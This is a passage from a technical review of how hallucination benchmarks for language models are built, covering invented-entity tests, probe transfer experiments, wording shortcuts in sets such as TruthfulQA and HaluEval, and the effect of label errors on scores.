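| Entities, specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and Jung and Gonen conclude that the invented entities are as plausible as real ones but less specific. The evidence for equal plausibility is weak. With only 12 real entities, a true difference of 0.58 points could easily miss significance. Raters also agreed on the plausibility of terms hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.06), so that average is a poor measure of how plausible readers find the names.

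Results from HalluLens suggest how much the choice of names and prompts matters. Bang and colleagues use prompts that take existence for granted, such as a request to describe a printer from the invented brand JetPrintIMIO, and generate new names for each test so that models can't learn them in training. Four models appear in both benchmarks:

| | PhantomBench, meaning | HalluLens |
|---|---|---|
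| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.0% | 49.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.5% | 86.4% |

Llama's rate is almost the same in PhantomBench and HalluLens, while Qwen's is more than four times as high in HalluLens. The prompts and judge models also differ, so odd names can't explain the whole difference. Still, a reader would judge Qwen slightly more reliable than Llama from PhantomBench, and much less reliable from HalluLens. A rate for invented entities should therefore come with a description of how the builder made the names, with examples.

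Invented names sound more natural when they follow the conventions of their category, such as a two-part Latin name for a species, or a place, an office and a year for an election. But a natural name made of ordinary parts is also more likely to belong to something real, so it needs more careful checking.

A builder can test whether invented names look real by mixing 50 of them with 50 obscure real ones and asking people familiar with the field to say which are which. Before the test, the builder replaces any real name that a participant recognises. Someone guessing at random will usually get between 40 and 60 of the 100 right, so a clearly higher score means that something in the names reveals which are real.

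### The attribute changes the rate

SyntHal has 15 kinds of question, each with 200 invented subjects. Two examples are "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" and "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" Lu and colleagues proposed that the way a model represents a relation, such as the one between a landmark and its country, explains why it answers some kinds of question more readily than others.

Inside the model, the landmark and the country each correspond to a list of numbers, or vector. For some relations, one simple formula converts the first vector into roughly the right second vector for every real example:

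predicted object = W × subject + b

Here W is a table of numbers and b is a vector, and both are fixed for the whole relation. Lu and colleagues call such relations linear. If the model has a general mapping from landmarks to countries, it can apply that mapping to Tedoso Hall too and produce a plausible country. For a relation without such a mapping, the model would need to have learned about the particular subject, and may be more likely to refuse when it hasn't.

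They fitted W and b on three quarters of the real examples of each relation. On the rest, they measured how much closer the predicted vector came to the direction of the correct object than the subject's own vector did:

linearity = average of [cos(predicted object, true object) − cos(subject, true object)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the paper's examples, landmark to country scores 0.94, star to constellation 0.92, and company to CEO 0.62.

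The four models invented answers more often for the more linear relations. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.84 in Mistral 7B. It stayed positive in every model when the researchers removed any single relation. They also had a language model score each name for how real, fictional or nonsensical it looked, and differences in these scores did not explain the correlation.

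A simpler explanation is that a model may guess more readily when there are few possible answers. There are only 88 constellations and about 200 countries, but any name could belong to a CEO. Lu and colleagues tested this by counting the answers to each relation in the real data, with common answers weighted more heavily. That count, together with which model was answering, accounted for 61% of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding linearity raised this to 65%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Linearity did add significantly when they used their other measures of the range of answers. The study is good evidence that the attribute asked about affects hallucination rates, but much weaker evidence about why.

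A builder should ask for the same attributes, in the same proportions, about invented and real things. If the builder asks for the country of invented landmarks and the CEO of real companies, a difference in the model's answers could be due to the attribute or to whether the thing exists.

The instruction had an even larger effect. These are hallucination rates averaged over the 15 relations:

| Instruction | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
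|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a single short phrase | 63.5% | 20.5% | 48.0% | 87.1% |
| None | 37.8% | 0.1% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Answer only if you know, otherwise say "I don't know" | 0% | 0.03% | 3.9% | 0% |

Lu and colleagues' main results come from the first row. With the last instruction, the models invented so little that their rates could not differ much between relations. Qwen2.5 7B's rate on invented things ranges from 0% to 87% within one set of questions, so a rate reported without its prompt is almost meaningless.

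### Whether invented things can stand in for obscure ones

Collecting and checking obscure real facts takes a lot of work. Jung and Gonen argue that a builder could use invented things instead, which would work if models respond to both in the same way.

One study compared invented names with rare real names, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common real names, which had at least 500. Each group contained roughly 2,000 names. Eight models answered the four basic kinds of question about terms and about entities, which gives 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 pairs of abstention rates. The rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with those for rare names, but at only 0.322 with those for common names.

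The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names, such as by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo. With common names, they more often accepted that the thing was real and said that the question didn't apply to it, as when asked for the location of an abstract idea.

Published figures from HalluLens also support this. Across its 13 models, the hallucination rate on all the short Wikipedia questions correlates with the rate on nonexistent entities at about 0.77, or 0.69 without the two Mistral models, which did badly on both. Two models can still rank in opposite order on the two tests. Claude 3 Haiku hallucinated on 19% of the Wikipedia questions and 40% of those about nonexistent entities, while Qwen2.5 14B did much worse than Haiku on the Wikipedia questions and better on nonexistent entities. The Wikipedia questions also range from easy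 to hard, so they are only a rough substitute for questions about obscure facts.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *HalluHard*. Their main benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more questions from a language model playing the user. The tested model must cite its sources, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge instead looks for invented packages and functions, and labels the whole response. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had an average hallucination rate across the four fields of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it.

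Fan and colleagues wanted to know whether rates like these came from a tendency to make things up or from the difficulty of obscure facts. They wrote 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Two groups were about real but obscure works: art by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Two more used the same templates with invented artworks and papers. The other three groups, on geography, history and science, mixed the obscure and the invented. One history question is described as "Extremely obscure or fabricated historical detail", which leaves unclear whether the detail is real, so only the 200 questions on art and research can be used for the comparison.

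In both subjects, models abstained more on the invented works and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues call the gap "pronounced" but show the rates only in a chart. With 50 questions in each group, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points for one model could be due to chance.

They suggest that the training data contains a little about an obscure work but nothing about an invented one. On this account, the model recognises the obscure work but can't recall the answer, and it guesses because guesses were sometimes rewarded in training. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that a signal for a familiar entity can make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. But the invented titles may also have been easier to spot. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented artwork, sounds more like a language model's title than "Surface 6", a real one.

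The two results can both be true, because a correlation doesn't show whether two rates are equal. Suppose that three models abstain as follows:

| | Invented | Obscure and real |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 40% |
| Model C | 50% | 20% |

The correlation is 1, which would support Jung and Gonen, but every model abstains 30 points less on the obscure things, as Fan and colleagues would predict. In this case, invented things would rank the models correctly but greatly underestimate how often they answer questions about obscure subjects. Some of those answers might also be right. To find the hallucination rate for obscure facts, a tester has to subtract correct answers as well as abstentions, but Jung and Gonen compare only abstentions.

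The studies also differ in their models and in what they count as obscure. Jung and Gonen used mostly small open-weight models, while Fan and colleagues included GPT-5.2. A paper with 40 citations may well appear in more training documents than a medical term with 15 matches in Dolma. If models guess because of traces in the training data, they should respond to the rarest real names much as they do to invented ones, and respond differently only to slightly better-known names.

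An experiment could test this with OLMo 7B, which Jung and Gonen include in their comparison. It was trained on Dolma, so the number of matches measures how often a name appeared in its own training text. A builder could sort names into those with no matches, 1 to 15, 16 to 499, and 500 or more, then ask for the same attributes in each group and record correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions separately. With 400 names in each group, chance alone would rarely produce differences of more than about 7 points. If invented things are a good substitute, the hallucination rates in the lowest two groups should be about the same. If Fan and colleagues are right, the rate should rise once names have some matches and fall again among names with many.

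## Wording questions so that style does not reveal the answer

Writers may be tempted to word questions about real and invented names differently. "Who painted *The Birth of Venus*?" is enough for a famous painting, but a question about an invented film seems bare without a director, a genre and a decade to make the film sound real. If the writer adds those details only to questions about invented films, a model can use length to tell which questions are about things that do not exist.

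Other differences arise just as innocently:

| Feature | How the difference arises | The shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Writers add details to make invented things believable | Long questions are about invented things |
| Template | Real and invented questions come from different sources | A certain opening phrase marks the invented ones |
| Detail requested | Real facts need an answer the tester can check, and invented ones do not | Requests for a name or a year are about real things |
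| Name frequency | The real names are famous, and the invented ones contain rare words or syllables | Unusual names are invented |

### Shortcuts in two older benchmarks

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone, which should have made the labels impossible to predict. It still chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

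Crowd workers had written the second sentences on request and had developed habits. They often used words such as "nobody" or "no" to contradict the first sentence. For a sentence that was only possibly true, they often added a purpose, which made the sentence longer. Three leading systems of the time scored about 85% to 87% on the whole test, but only 69% to 73% on the examples the classifier had got wrong.

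The second case is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In one multiple-choice version, each question has one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, many of which paraphrase each other. If two options both give smoking cannabis as the subject of "Puff the Magic Dragon", neither can be the only correct answer, so a test-taker can rule out both. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) combined this rule with another, picking the odd one out. In theory, the two rules give 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. A language model that applied them reached about two thirds.

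In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer per question, similar in format and length where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which Evans and colleagues took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 20% with five.

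The new version has its own shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of the answers: word count, average token length, variety of vocabulary, hedging, number of negations, and whether the answer opens with a negation. Without seeing the questions, the classifier distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this gap is expected in a benchmark about misconceptions, where the correct answer is often "no", but it favors models that tend to disagree.

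Answer length is an even stronger clue in HaluEval QA, a set of correct and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the correct ones. The same six features give an AUROC of 0.973. In a later benchmark, HaluBench, 10,000 of the 14,900 examples come from HaluEval QA and have the same problem.

### A set with eight categories

Ardoin and colleagues tested Llama 3 with questions from a set of 1,510 prompts in eight categories, each with a balanced mix of known and invented things. Each of five categories uses a single task. For example, every airport prompt asks about passenger traffic, so the task cannot reveal whether the airport is real. The medical, legal and cultural prompts, which language models helped to write, each ask something different. They are closer to what users ask, but their wording can vary depending on whether the subject is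 known or invented.

The researchers recorded Llama's activations at layer 14, at the end of each prompt, and used sparse principal component analysis to reduce the 4,096 numbers to two. This method finds the main ways in which the prompts differ, without using the labels. They then trained a classifier on these two numbers to separate known things from invented ones. They trained it on one category at a time and tested it on the others, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

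| Category | Prompts | Task | Trained and tested on this category | Trained on this, tested on the rest | Trained on the rest, tested on this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 200 | Define | 100% | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| French words | 200 | Give a synonym, in French | 100% | 83.6% | 97.0% |
| Proteins | 300 | Describe the function | 98.6% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Celebrities | 200 | Write a short biography | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |
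| Airports | 200 | Estimate the traffic | 96.5% | 74.3% | 94.5% |
| Medical | 200 | Varied | 75.0% | 51.2% | 92.5% |
| Legal | 110 | Varied | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| Culture | 100 | Varied | 97.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

In the original table, the columns are the training categories and the rows are the test categories, though the two are easy to mix up. The average of the seven results in the Medical column, weighted by the number of prompts, is 51.3%. This matches the printed 51.2% apart from rounding, which confirms which axis is which.

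If a classifier works well on categories it wasn't trained on, it can't be relying on a shortcut that exists only in its training category. A classifier trained on celebrities sorted 93% of the French words correctly, which it could not have done by recognising the phrasing of a request for a biography. The signal therefore does not depend on one template, subject or language.

A classifier could also transfer well by using a difference that appears in all eight categories. For example, the known things tend to be famous in every category, and invented names may break into more tokens than familiar ones.

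The labels also record whether each subject is real, not how Llama answered. Llama rejected some of the invented subjects, including a film called *Echoes of a Silent Moon*, so the classifier separates real from invented subjects rather than correct answers from confabulations.

### Why the medical questions transferred so badly

A classifier trained on the medical questions was barely better than guessing on everything else, but classifiers trained on the other categories sorted 92.5% of the medical questions correctly. The shared signal is therefore present in the medical questions, and the first result does not show that Llama represents ignorance about medicine in its own way.

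The compression step is a more likely cause. Because it ignores the labels, the two numbers it keeps may describe some other difference, such as that between questions about drugs and questions about diseases. The classifier reached only 75% even on its own category, which fits this explanation. Results from other models fit it too:

- In Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, classifiers trained on the same medical prompts scored 92% and 94% on the other categories.
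- In Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model with a different architecture, the figure was 53% with the compression step and 89% without it.

The varied wording may have caused the compression to pick up more irrelevant differences, but this cannot fully explain the poor transfer, since the legal and cultural questions also vary and transferred well. Before attributing poor transfer to the questions, a builder should repeat the test without compression and on a second model.

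The airports have a more specific weakness, which is that many of the invented names may share a word. The paper prints three of them, Göteborg Bao'an, London Bao'an and Istanbul Bao'an, which all include part of the name of the real airport in Shenzhen. If many of the others do too, a classifier can sort airports by that word and learn nothing that helps with proteins. Three examples do not show how common the pattern is, but it would explain why classifiers trained on airports scored 96.5% on airports and 74.3% elsewhere. Results for Qwen were similar, with scores elsewhere of 68% for the smaller model and 57% for the larger.

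### Asking about spelling instead of facts

A name's spelling could also produce the signal. Ardoin and colleagues tested this by keeping the same names and changing the request. Some of the new requests needed knowledge of the person or word, and others needed only the letters or sound of the name or word. They trained a classifier on each version and tested it on the original prompts in the other categories.

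| Request in the training prompts | Celebrity names | English words |
|---|---|---|
| Biography, or definition | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| The same, in a looser wording | 89.6% | 94.7% |
| Date of birth, or synonym | 93.9% | 83.5% |
| Last letter | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| Whether it rhymes with a given word | 47.8% | 45.7% |
| The name or word in reverse | 71.2% | 67.4% |

The result counts against the simplest explanation based on spelling, that the look of an invented name is enough to produce the signal. If it were, the signal should also have appeared when the model was asked for the name's last letter, but for celebrities the classifier's performance fell from about 90% to chance. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the classifier detects a reaction to being asked for facts, not just whether the name is known.

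That conclusion is a little too strong, because the test shows only that a classifier trained on last-letter prompts does not work on other prompts. The compression may again be responsible. When the answer to every prompt is a letter, the activations could well differ mostly in which letter the model is about to write. They might still contain a sign that the name is unfamiliar, in a direction that the two remaining numbers leave out. Training and testing a classifier on last-letter prompts without compression would settle this. A score near 50% would mean that the sign was absent or very weak, while a high score would mean that it was present in a different form.

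The classifier's 71.2% accuracy on the reversal task also needs explaining, since it is well above chance. Familiar names may be easier to spell backwards, in which case the classifier detected a difference in difficulty. Or the model may retrieve stored information about a name whenever it has to process the whole name. The accuracy figure is consistent with both explanations.

The control used the same requests for known and invented names, so its result applies to the names and not to how questions are worded. The medical, legal and cultural questions need a separate check.

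### Rewriting the questions about culture

The paper includes three questions about real works, which ask who painted *The Birth of Venus*, which city is the main setting of *Les Misérables*, and when Beyoncé released *Lemonade*. The questions are 6, 12 and 8 words long.

The four questions about invented works are 19, 20, 16 and 15 words long. The first asks how the film *Echoes of a Silent Moon*, by Lars Henrich, redefined science fiction in the 1970s. The second is about the protagonist of *The Harbinger's Tale*, which it calls "a widely studied work of historical fiction by Alain Routh". The third asks for the historical significance of *The Song of Seraphim*, by "the legendary composer Ansel Roemer". The fourth asks how the sculptor Lysandre Korran conveyed movement in *The Dance of the Veiled Flame*.

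Labeling every question longer than 12 words as invented sorts all seven examples correctly. The type of answer requested also separates them, since the questions about real works ask for a city, a person or a year, while the others ask for an interpretation. Praise such as "legendary" appears only with the invented works. The other 93 questions may be worded differently, but a builder who finds this pattern in a sample should check the whole category.

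The flaw does not invalidate the transfer result. A classifier trained only on celebrities, where every prompt makes the same kind of request, sorted 98% of the Culture questions correctly, so it did not need to learn their length. The flaw may distort results from within the category, such as the 97% for training and testing on Culture, and any direction extracted from these questions alone.

The easiest repair is to cut the invented questions down and pair each with a real work whose title has a similar form, as in these three pairs:

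| Real | Invented |
|---|---|
| Who directed *Diary of a Country Priest*? | Who directed *Echoes of a Silent Moon*? |
| Who wrote *The Handmaid's Tale*? | Who wrote *The Harbinger's Tale*? |
| Who composed *The Dream of Gerontius*? | Who composed *The Song of Seraphim*? |

The questions in each pair have the same number of words, ask for the same attribute and differ only in the title. However, removing the invented creators means that an invented title may match a real work. Even if no novelist called Alain Routh wrote *The Harbinger's Tale*, somebody else may have used that title. The builder has to check every title again on its own and test whether the model knows who directed the Bresson film.

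A builder who wants long questions can lengthen the real ones instead: "What role did the protagonist play in *The Handmaid's Tale*, a widely studied work of dystopian fiction by Margaret Atwood?" This has 20 words, like the question about *The Harbinger's Tale*. Both questions also presuppose that the book exists, which matters because questions with such presuppositions raised hallucination rates in *PhantomBench*.

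The best set uses both forms for both kinds of work. With 100 questions, that means 25 in each cell:

| | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| Real work | 25 | 25 |
| Invented work | 25 | 25 |

Length now carries no information about the label. In an unbalanced set, a direction computed from averages would absorb part of the effect of length. If a long question shifts the activations by a fixed amount, that part is:

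(share of invented questions that are long − share of real questions that are long) × effect of length

If 80% of the invented questions and 20% of the real ones are long, the direction includes 60% of the length effect. In the balanced set, half of each group is long, so the direction includes none of it. The builder can also measure the length effect separately, by subtracting the average for short questions from the average for long ones, and check how closely the two directions align.

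### When the wording or the name suggests an answer

Associations can also mislead the model under test. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this by training small language models on invented people, so that they controlled exactly which facts each model could learn. They generated 20,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. Half of these people appeared in the training text, each in 50 differently worded profiles.

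The researchers then linked surnames to attributes. A number ρ, between 0 and 1, set the strength of the link. With probability ρ, a person's attribute was the one assigned to the surname, and otherwise it was random. With *k* possible values, the chance that a surname points to the right one is:

P(match) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

To test hallucination detectors, they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of invented people who differed from them only in the middle name. This is a well-matched contrast, since the wording, first name and surname are the same. The detectors were a probe, an attention score and three measures of uncertainty. One of the three was perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own answer a high probability:

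perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell as ρ rose, and most were of little use at ρ = 0.9. The pattern was the same when the researchers taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Perplexity does not reliably separate unknown people from known ones when ρ is high. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities, each a single token, and a model has learned the odds exactly. Asked about an unknown person at ρ = 0, it gives its answer a probability of 0.01, so the perplexity is 100. At ρ = 0.9, the probability is 0.901 and the perplexity is about 1.1. For a person whose birth city it has learned well, the perplexity is close to 1. Ordinary variation between questions can hide such a small gap between unknown and known people.

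A second experiment linked the template to the attribute. During fine-tuning, questions about a person's profession used one fixed template with probability ρ_style and a random template otherwise. Without the link, perplexity separated known from unknown people almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. Its AUROC fell steeply as the link grew stronger, and most other detectors also got worse. Wang and colleagues show the AUROC values for the other link strengths only in a chart.

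They also trained models to say "I don't know" about unknown people, and applied the template link only to those people. As the link strengthened, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown ones. The models may have learned to refuse when they saw the template rather than when the person was unfamiliar. They would then refuse questions about known people that used the template and invent answers about unknown people when it was absent. Training abstention on a contrastive set carries the same risk if the unanswerable questions have their own style.

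The long Culture questions are a flaw in the test set, which can make a poor detector look good. In these experiments the association is in the model's training data, and a strong association there can make a good detector fail. A detector that works on questions about a drug called Zymeloxil may fail on a question about the birthplace of an invented man with a Russian surname, because the surname suggests a country and the model answers confidently.

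Evidence from larger models suggests the same but is less conclusive. Wang and colleagues sorted SimpleQA questions by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. In one example, the question was which society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which often appears alongside the words "computer scientist". The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors did little better than chance on two open-weight models. But the researchers did not set the amount of overlap themselves, so those questions may also differ in subject or difficulty.

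A person's name can suggest some attributes, such as a birthplace, but not others, such as a birth date. A builder can allow for this by including both kinds of attribute and reporting a detector's AUROC separately for each kind.

### Checking templates, length and names

The first and easiest check is to replace every name with a blank and compare the questions that remain, which are identical in a perfectly matched pair. If a set uses several templates, the check also involves counting the questions about real and invented names in each one and rewriting questions until the counts match. Instructions, system prompts, punctuation and language also need to match between the two groups, because they all affect the activations a probe reads.

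The next step is to match length and name frequency. Length should be counted in the tested model's tokens as well as in words, because "Zymeloxil" may break into several tokens where "aspirin" takes one or two. An invented name should never occur in the training data, so a builder can match only the frequency of its parts. Wang and colleagues did this in their refusal test by drawing the unknown people's names from the same distribution as the known people's. For a coined word such as a drug name, the nearest equivalent is to pair it with the name of a real but rare drug that has a similar ending and number of syllables.

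The builder should compare the full distributions of the real and invented questions, or match within pairs, rather than match only the averages. If the real questions all have 12 words and half of the invented ones have 6 and half have 18, both sets average 12 words, but the length still reveals every label.

### Training a classifier on surface features alone

The first two checks cover only the differences the builder thought of. The third check is to train a simple classifier on the questions' surface features, without access to the tested model, and see how well it predicts the labels. Useful features include the number of words and tokens, the opening word, the number of capital letters, and the individual words.

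Running the classifier twice, once with the names blanked out and once on the names alone, gives a clearer result. In the first run, it should do no better than chance, and a higher score means the wording reveals the answer. In the second, it will often beat chance, because invented names are rarely perfect imitations of real ones. The second score shows how much of a probe's performance the names could explain.

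Both questions of a matched pair should go in the training set or both in the test set, as Namjoo and colleagues did with their pairs of answers. If one question about a film's director is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the words they share will point to the wrong label, and the classifier may look weaker than it is.

Suppose that a set has 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. Of the invented ones, 40 are long, and of the real ones, 10 are. The rule "long means invented" then gets these right:

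- Invented and long: 40
- Real and short: 40
- Total: 80 out of 100

The AUROC of length alone is also 0.80. If a probe of the model's activations scores 85%, it adds 5 percentage points to what length already provides, whereas comparing it with guessing would suggest a gain of 35 points. Even the 5-point gain is uncertain. In the clearest case, the probe gets five questions right that the length rule gets wrong, and the rule gets none right that the probe gets wrong. If the two were equally accurate, five disagreements would still all favor the same one by chance one time in 16.

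The small gain does not prove that the probe uses length, because a probe could score 85% without it. The 20 questions that break the rule, namely the 10 short invented ones and the 10 long real ones, show the difference:

| | 80 questions that fit the rule | 20 questions that break it | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that relies mainly on length | 80 correct | 5 correct | 85 |
| Probe that ignores length | 68 correct | 17 correct | 85 |

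Both probes are 85% accurate overall, but the first fails on three quarters of the exceptions, while the second is equally accurate on both groups. Reporting only the total would hide this difference, so a builder should also report the surface classifier's score and the probe's accuracy on the exceptions.

### Repairing a set that fails

If the surface classifier scores well above chance, the builder can remove questions or rewrite them. Removal is quicker but can create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues note that if a builder deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then mostly marks the other two labels. They recommend balancing such features across the labels instead of eliminating them.

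Namjoo and colleagues deal with this by retraining their classifier each time they remove pairs. Their method kept 476 of the 790 pairs in the two-answer version of TruthfulQA and lowered the AUROC of the six features from 0.715 to 0.528. Removing pairs in an order fixed at the start never lowered the AUROC below 0.583. The ranking of 14 open-weight models stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915.

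The method removed 40% of the questions and balances only the six features it measures. A fine-tuned language model that saw only the answers had reached 83% accuracy on the same version of TruthfulQA, far above the 68.9% reached using the six features. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, since a model can often tell that a statement is false without seeing the question, but some may come from wording that the six features miss.

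Rewriting suits a hallucination set better, because a builder can shorten a question about an invented film in a few seconds. The builder then needs to check that the rewritten question's label is still correct, as the case of *The Harbinger's Tale* shows.

### Holding out whole styles

The last check is to train a probe on some styles of question and test it on others. The test data should contain templates, tasks or languages that are absent from the training data. A random split would put the same templates in both sets, along with any shortcuts they contain. The transfer test by Ardoin and colleagues holds out whole categories. Simhi and colleagues tested across prompt settings and found that probes trained on errors induced by one setting could also detect errors induced by another.

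Like the transfer test, holding out styles misses any shortcut that is present in every style. A builder can expose such a shortcut with a small extra test set in which the suspected shortcut favours the false answer. Namjoo and colleagues collected 131 questions whose false answers have the length, the hedging and the opening "no" that are typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. On these questions, a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA was right 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When trained on the 476 cleaned pairs, it reached 45.0%. Cleaning had removed much of the classifier's dependence on wording but had not taught it to recognise true answers.

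For a set like the Culture questions, the reversed test would use short questions about invented works and long, flattering questions about real ones. Accuracy well below 50% would mean the probe had learned the style of the questions. If accuracy stayed as high as on the original set, the builder could rule out length and praise as the explanation, but the fame of the works might still explain it.

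## Checking questions written by people and by models

A carefully worded question is still faulty if its invented film turns out to exist, or if the reference answer for a real film names the wrong director. Someone has to check each label against the facts, so larger sets take more checking.

Builders use language models to write questions because people are slow and expensive. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *C-FAITH*, used one to turn 1,399 Chinese encyclopedia articles into 60,702 test items. Models can write invented names, questions, reference answers, false answers and paraphrases, but they bring their own faults:

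| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| An invented thing exists | A small press has already published a novel with the "new" title |
| The reference answer is wrong | The model wrote the answer from memory and misremembered it |
| A paraphrase contains a hint | "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" becomes "Which author of *Emma* also wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" |
| Phrasing repeats | Dozens of invented films have titles that begin with *Echoes of* |
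| The set suits the model that wrote it | A model asked for hard questions picks facts that it happens to know |

The last fault also affects comparisons between models. If a model writes both the question and the answer from memory, the test measures agreement with that model. A related model that learned the same false claim gets credit for repeating it, while a model that answers correctly loses a point.

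### What a small error rate does to a score

Suppose that 5% of the "nonexistent" things in a set are real, and that the tested model knows them all and describes them correctly. On the things that really are invented, it hallucinates 2% of the time. The test counts every description as a hallucination, so the measured rate is:

measured rate = *e* × *k* + (1 − *e*) × *h*

*e* is the share of items that are real, *k* is the share of those that the model answers, and *h* is the true hallucination rate. In this case, the recorded rate is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, or 6.9%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded hallucinations are correct answers.

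Such errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model hallucinates on 4% of the invented things, but has never encountered the real ones and abstains on all of them. Its measured rate is 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8%. That is about half the first model's measured rate, even though the second model hallucinates twice as often on invented things.

Wrong reference answers distort results on factual controls in the same way. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly appears to get 5% of them wrong. These errors mattered less when models hallucinated on half the questions, but they can account for most of the measured error rate of a model that rarely hallucinates.

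### How ChatGPT wrote the false answers in HaluEval

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write 30,000 false texts to test whether language models could recognise a hallucination. A third of them were answers to questions, which they made as follows:

1. Take a question, its correct answer and a supporting passage from HotpotQA, an existing collection of questions.
2. Tell ChatGPT to write a plausible but false answer by contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, or reasoning badly from the passage. The answer may be about five words longer than the correct one.
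3. Get a second false answer by teaching ChatGPT the same instructions piece by piece in a conversation.
4. Show ChatGPT both false answers, ask it to choose the "best and correct" one, and keep its choice.

One question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The correct answer is the Conservatives, but ChatGPT answered Labour.

The last step was meant to select the most plausible false answer, but it also favours answers that happen to be true. Suppose that 3% of ChatGPT's "false" answers are actually correct, and that it always selects a correct answer over a false one. The chance that at least one of two answers is correct is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, so the filter would nearly double the share of wrong labels. Answers that are too general cause a similar problem, because "in Europe" is a vague but true answer to a question about where a French town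 is.

*HalluSAE* (2026) reports removing 76 of 1,876 HaluEval samples (4%) as ambiguous. Of these, 23 lacked a unit, such as "330" without "metres", and 19 gave an answer at the wrong level of detail, such as "China" for "Beijing". Another 18 were partly correct, and GPT-4o and the human reviewers disagreed on the remaining 16.

A larger problem is that length reveals which answers are false. ChatGPT was allowed to make the false answers five words longer, which already made length a clue, and it exceeded that limit. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), about 90% of the correct answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Labeling every answer of 25 characters or more as false, and the rest as correct, would therefore be right about 92% of the time on a set with equal numbers of correct and false answers. ChatGPT, judging the answers without being told about this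 pattern, was right 62.6% of the time.

Wrong answers in HaluEval are longer partly because of how Li and colleagues made the set, but *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers were also longer when a model wrote them in the ordinary way. HaluEval exaggerates the difference, so a detector that learns it from HaluEval may do much worse on natural answers.

The mistakes in these answers may also be unnatural. *UHGEval* (2023) objects that ChatGPT wrote them under instructions to fail in particular ways, and instead collects hallucinations from text that models wrote freely. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 false answers from HaluEval to questions about numbers. Most replaced the correct number with another that had the same number of digits. Such answers are a poor test of whether a detector can catch errors that change the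 number of digits, such as a dropped zero.

HaluEval also includes 5,000 ChatGPT responses to ordinary requests. Three people labelled each response, and 19.5% contained a hallucination by majority vote. The labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81, although Li and colleagues had chosen them partly for their agreement with the researchers. The 19.5% is not ChatGPT's overall hallucination rate, because the researchers had kept only the requests on which its answers varied most.

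Researchers still use the question part of HaluEval. *CHORD* (2026) has models write their own answers from the supplied passages and uses ChatGPT's false answers only to help mark them. This avoids the shortcut based on length, but any errors in the questions and reference answers remain.

### What written rules and a second check add

Zhang and colleagues built C-FAITH with HaluAgent, a system that gives separate jobs to copies of one language model, Qwen2 72B. Some copies read an encyclopedia article and write a question, a correct answer, three false answers and a label for each type of error, such as a wrong date or a made-up reference. Other copies check the results against rules the researchers wrote by hand and discard anything that fails or seems doubtful.

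Three people judged random samples of 300 correct answers, 300 false answers and 300 labels, both with and without the checking stage:

| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that were correct | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| False answers that were false | 92.0% | 99.0% |
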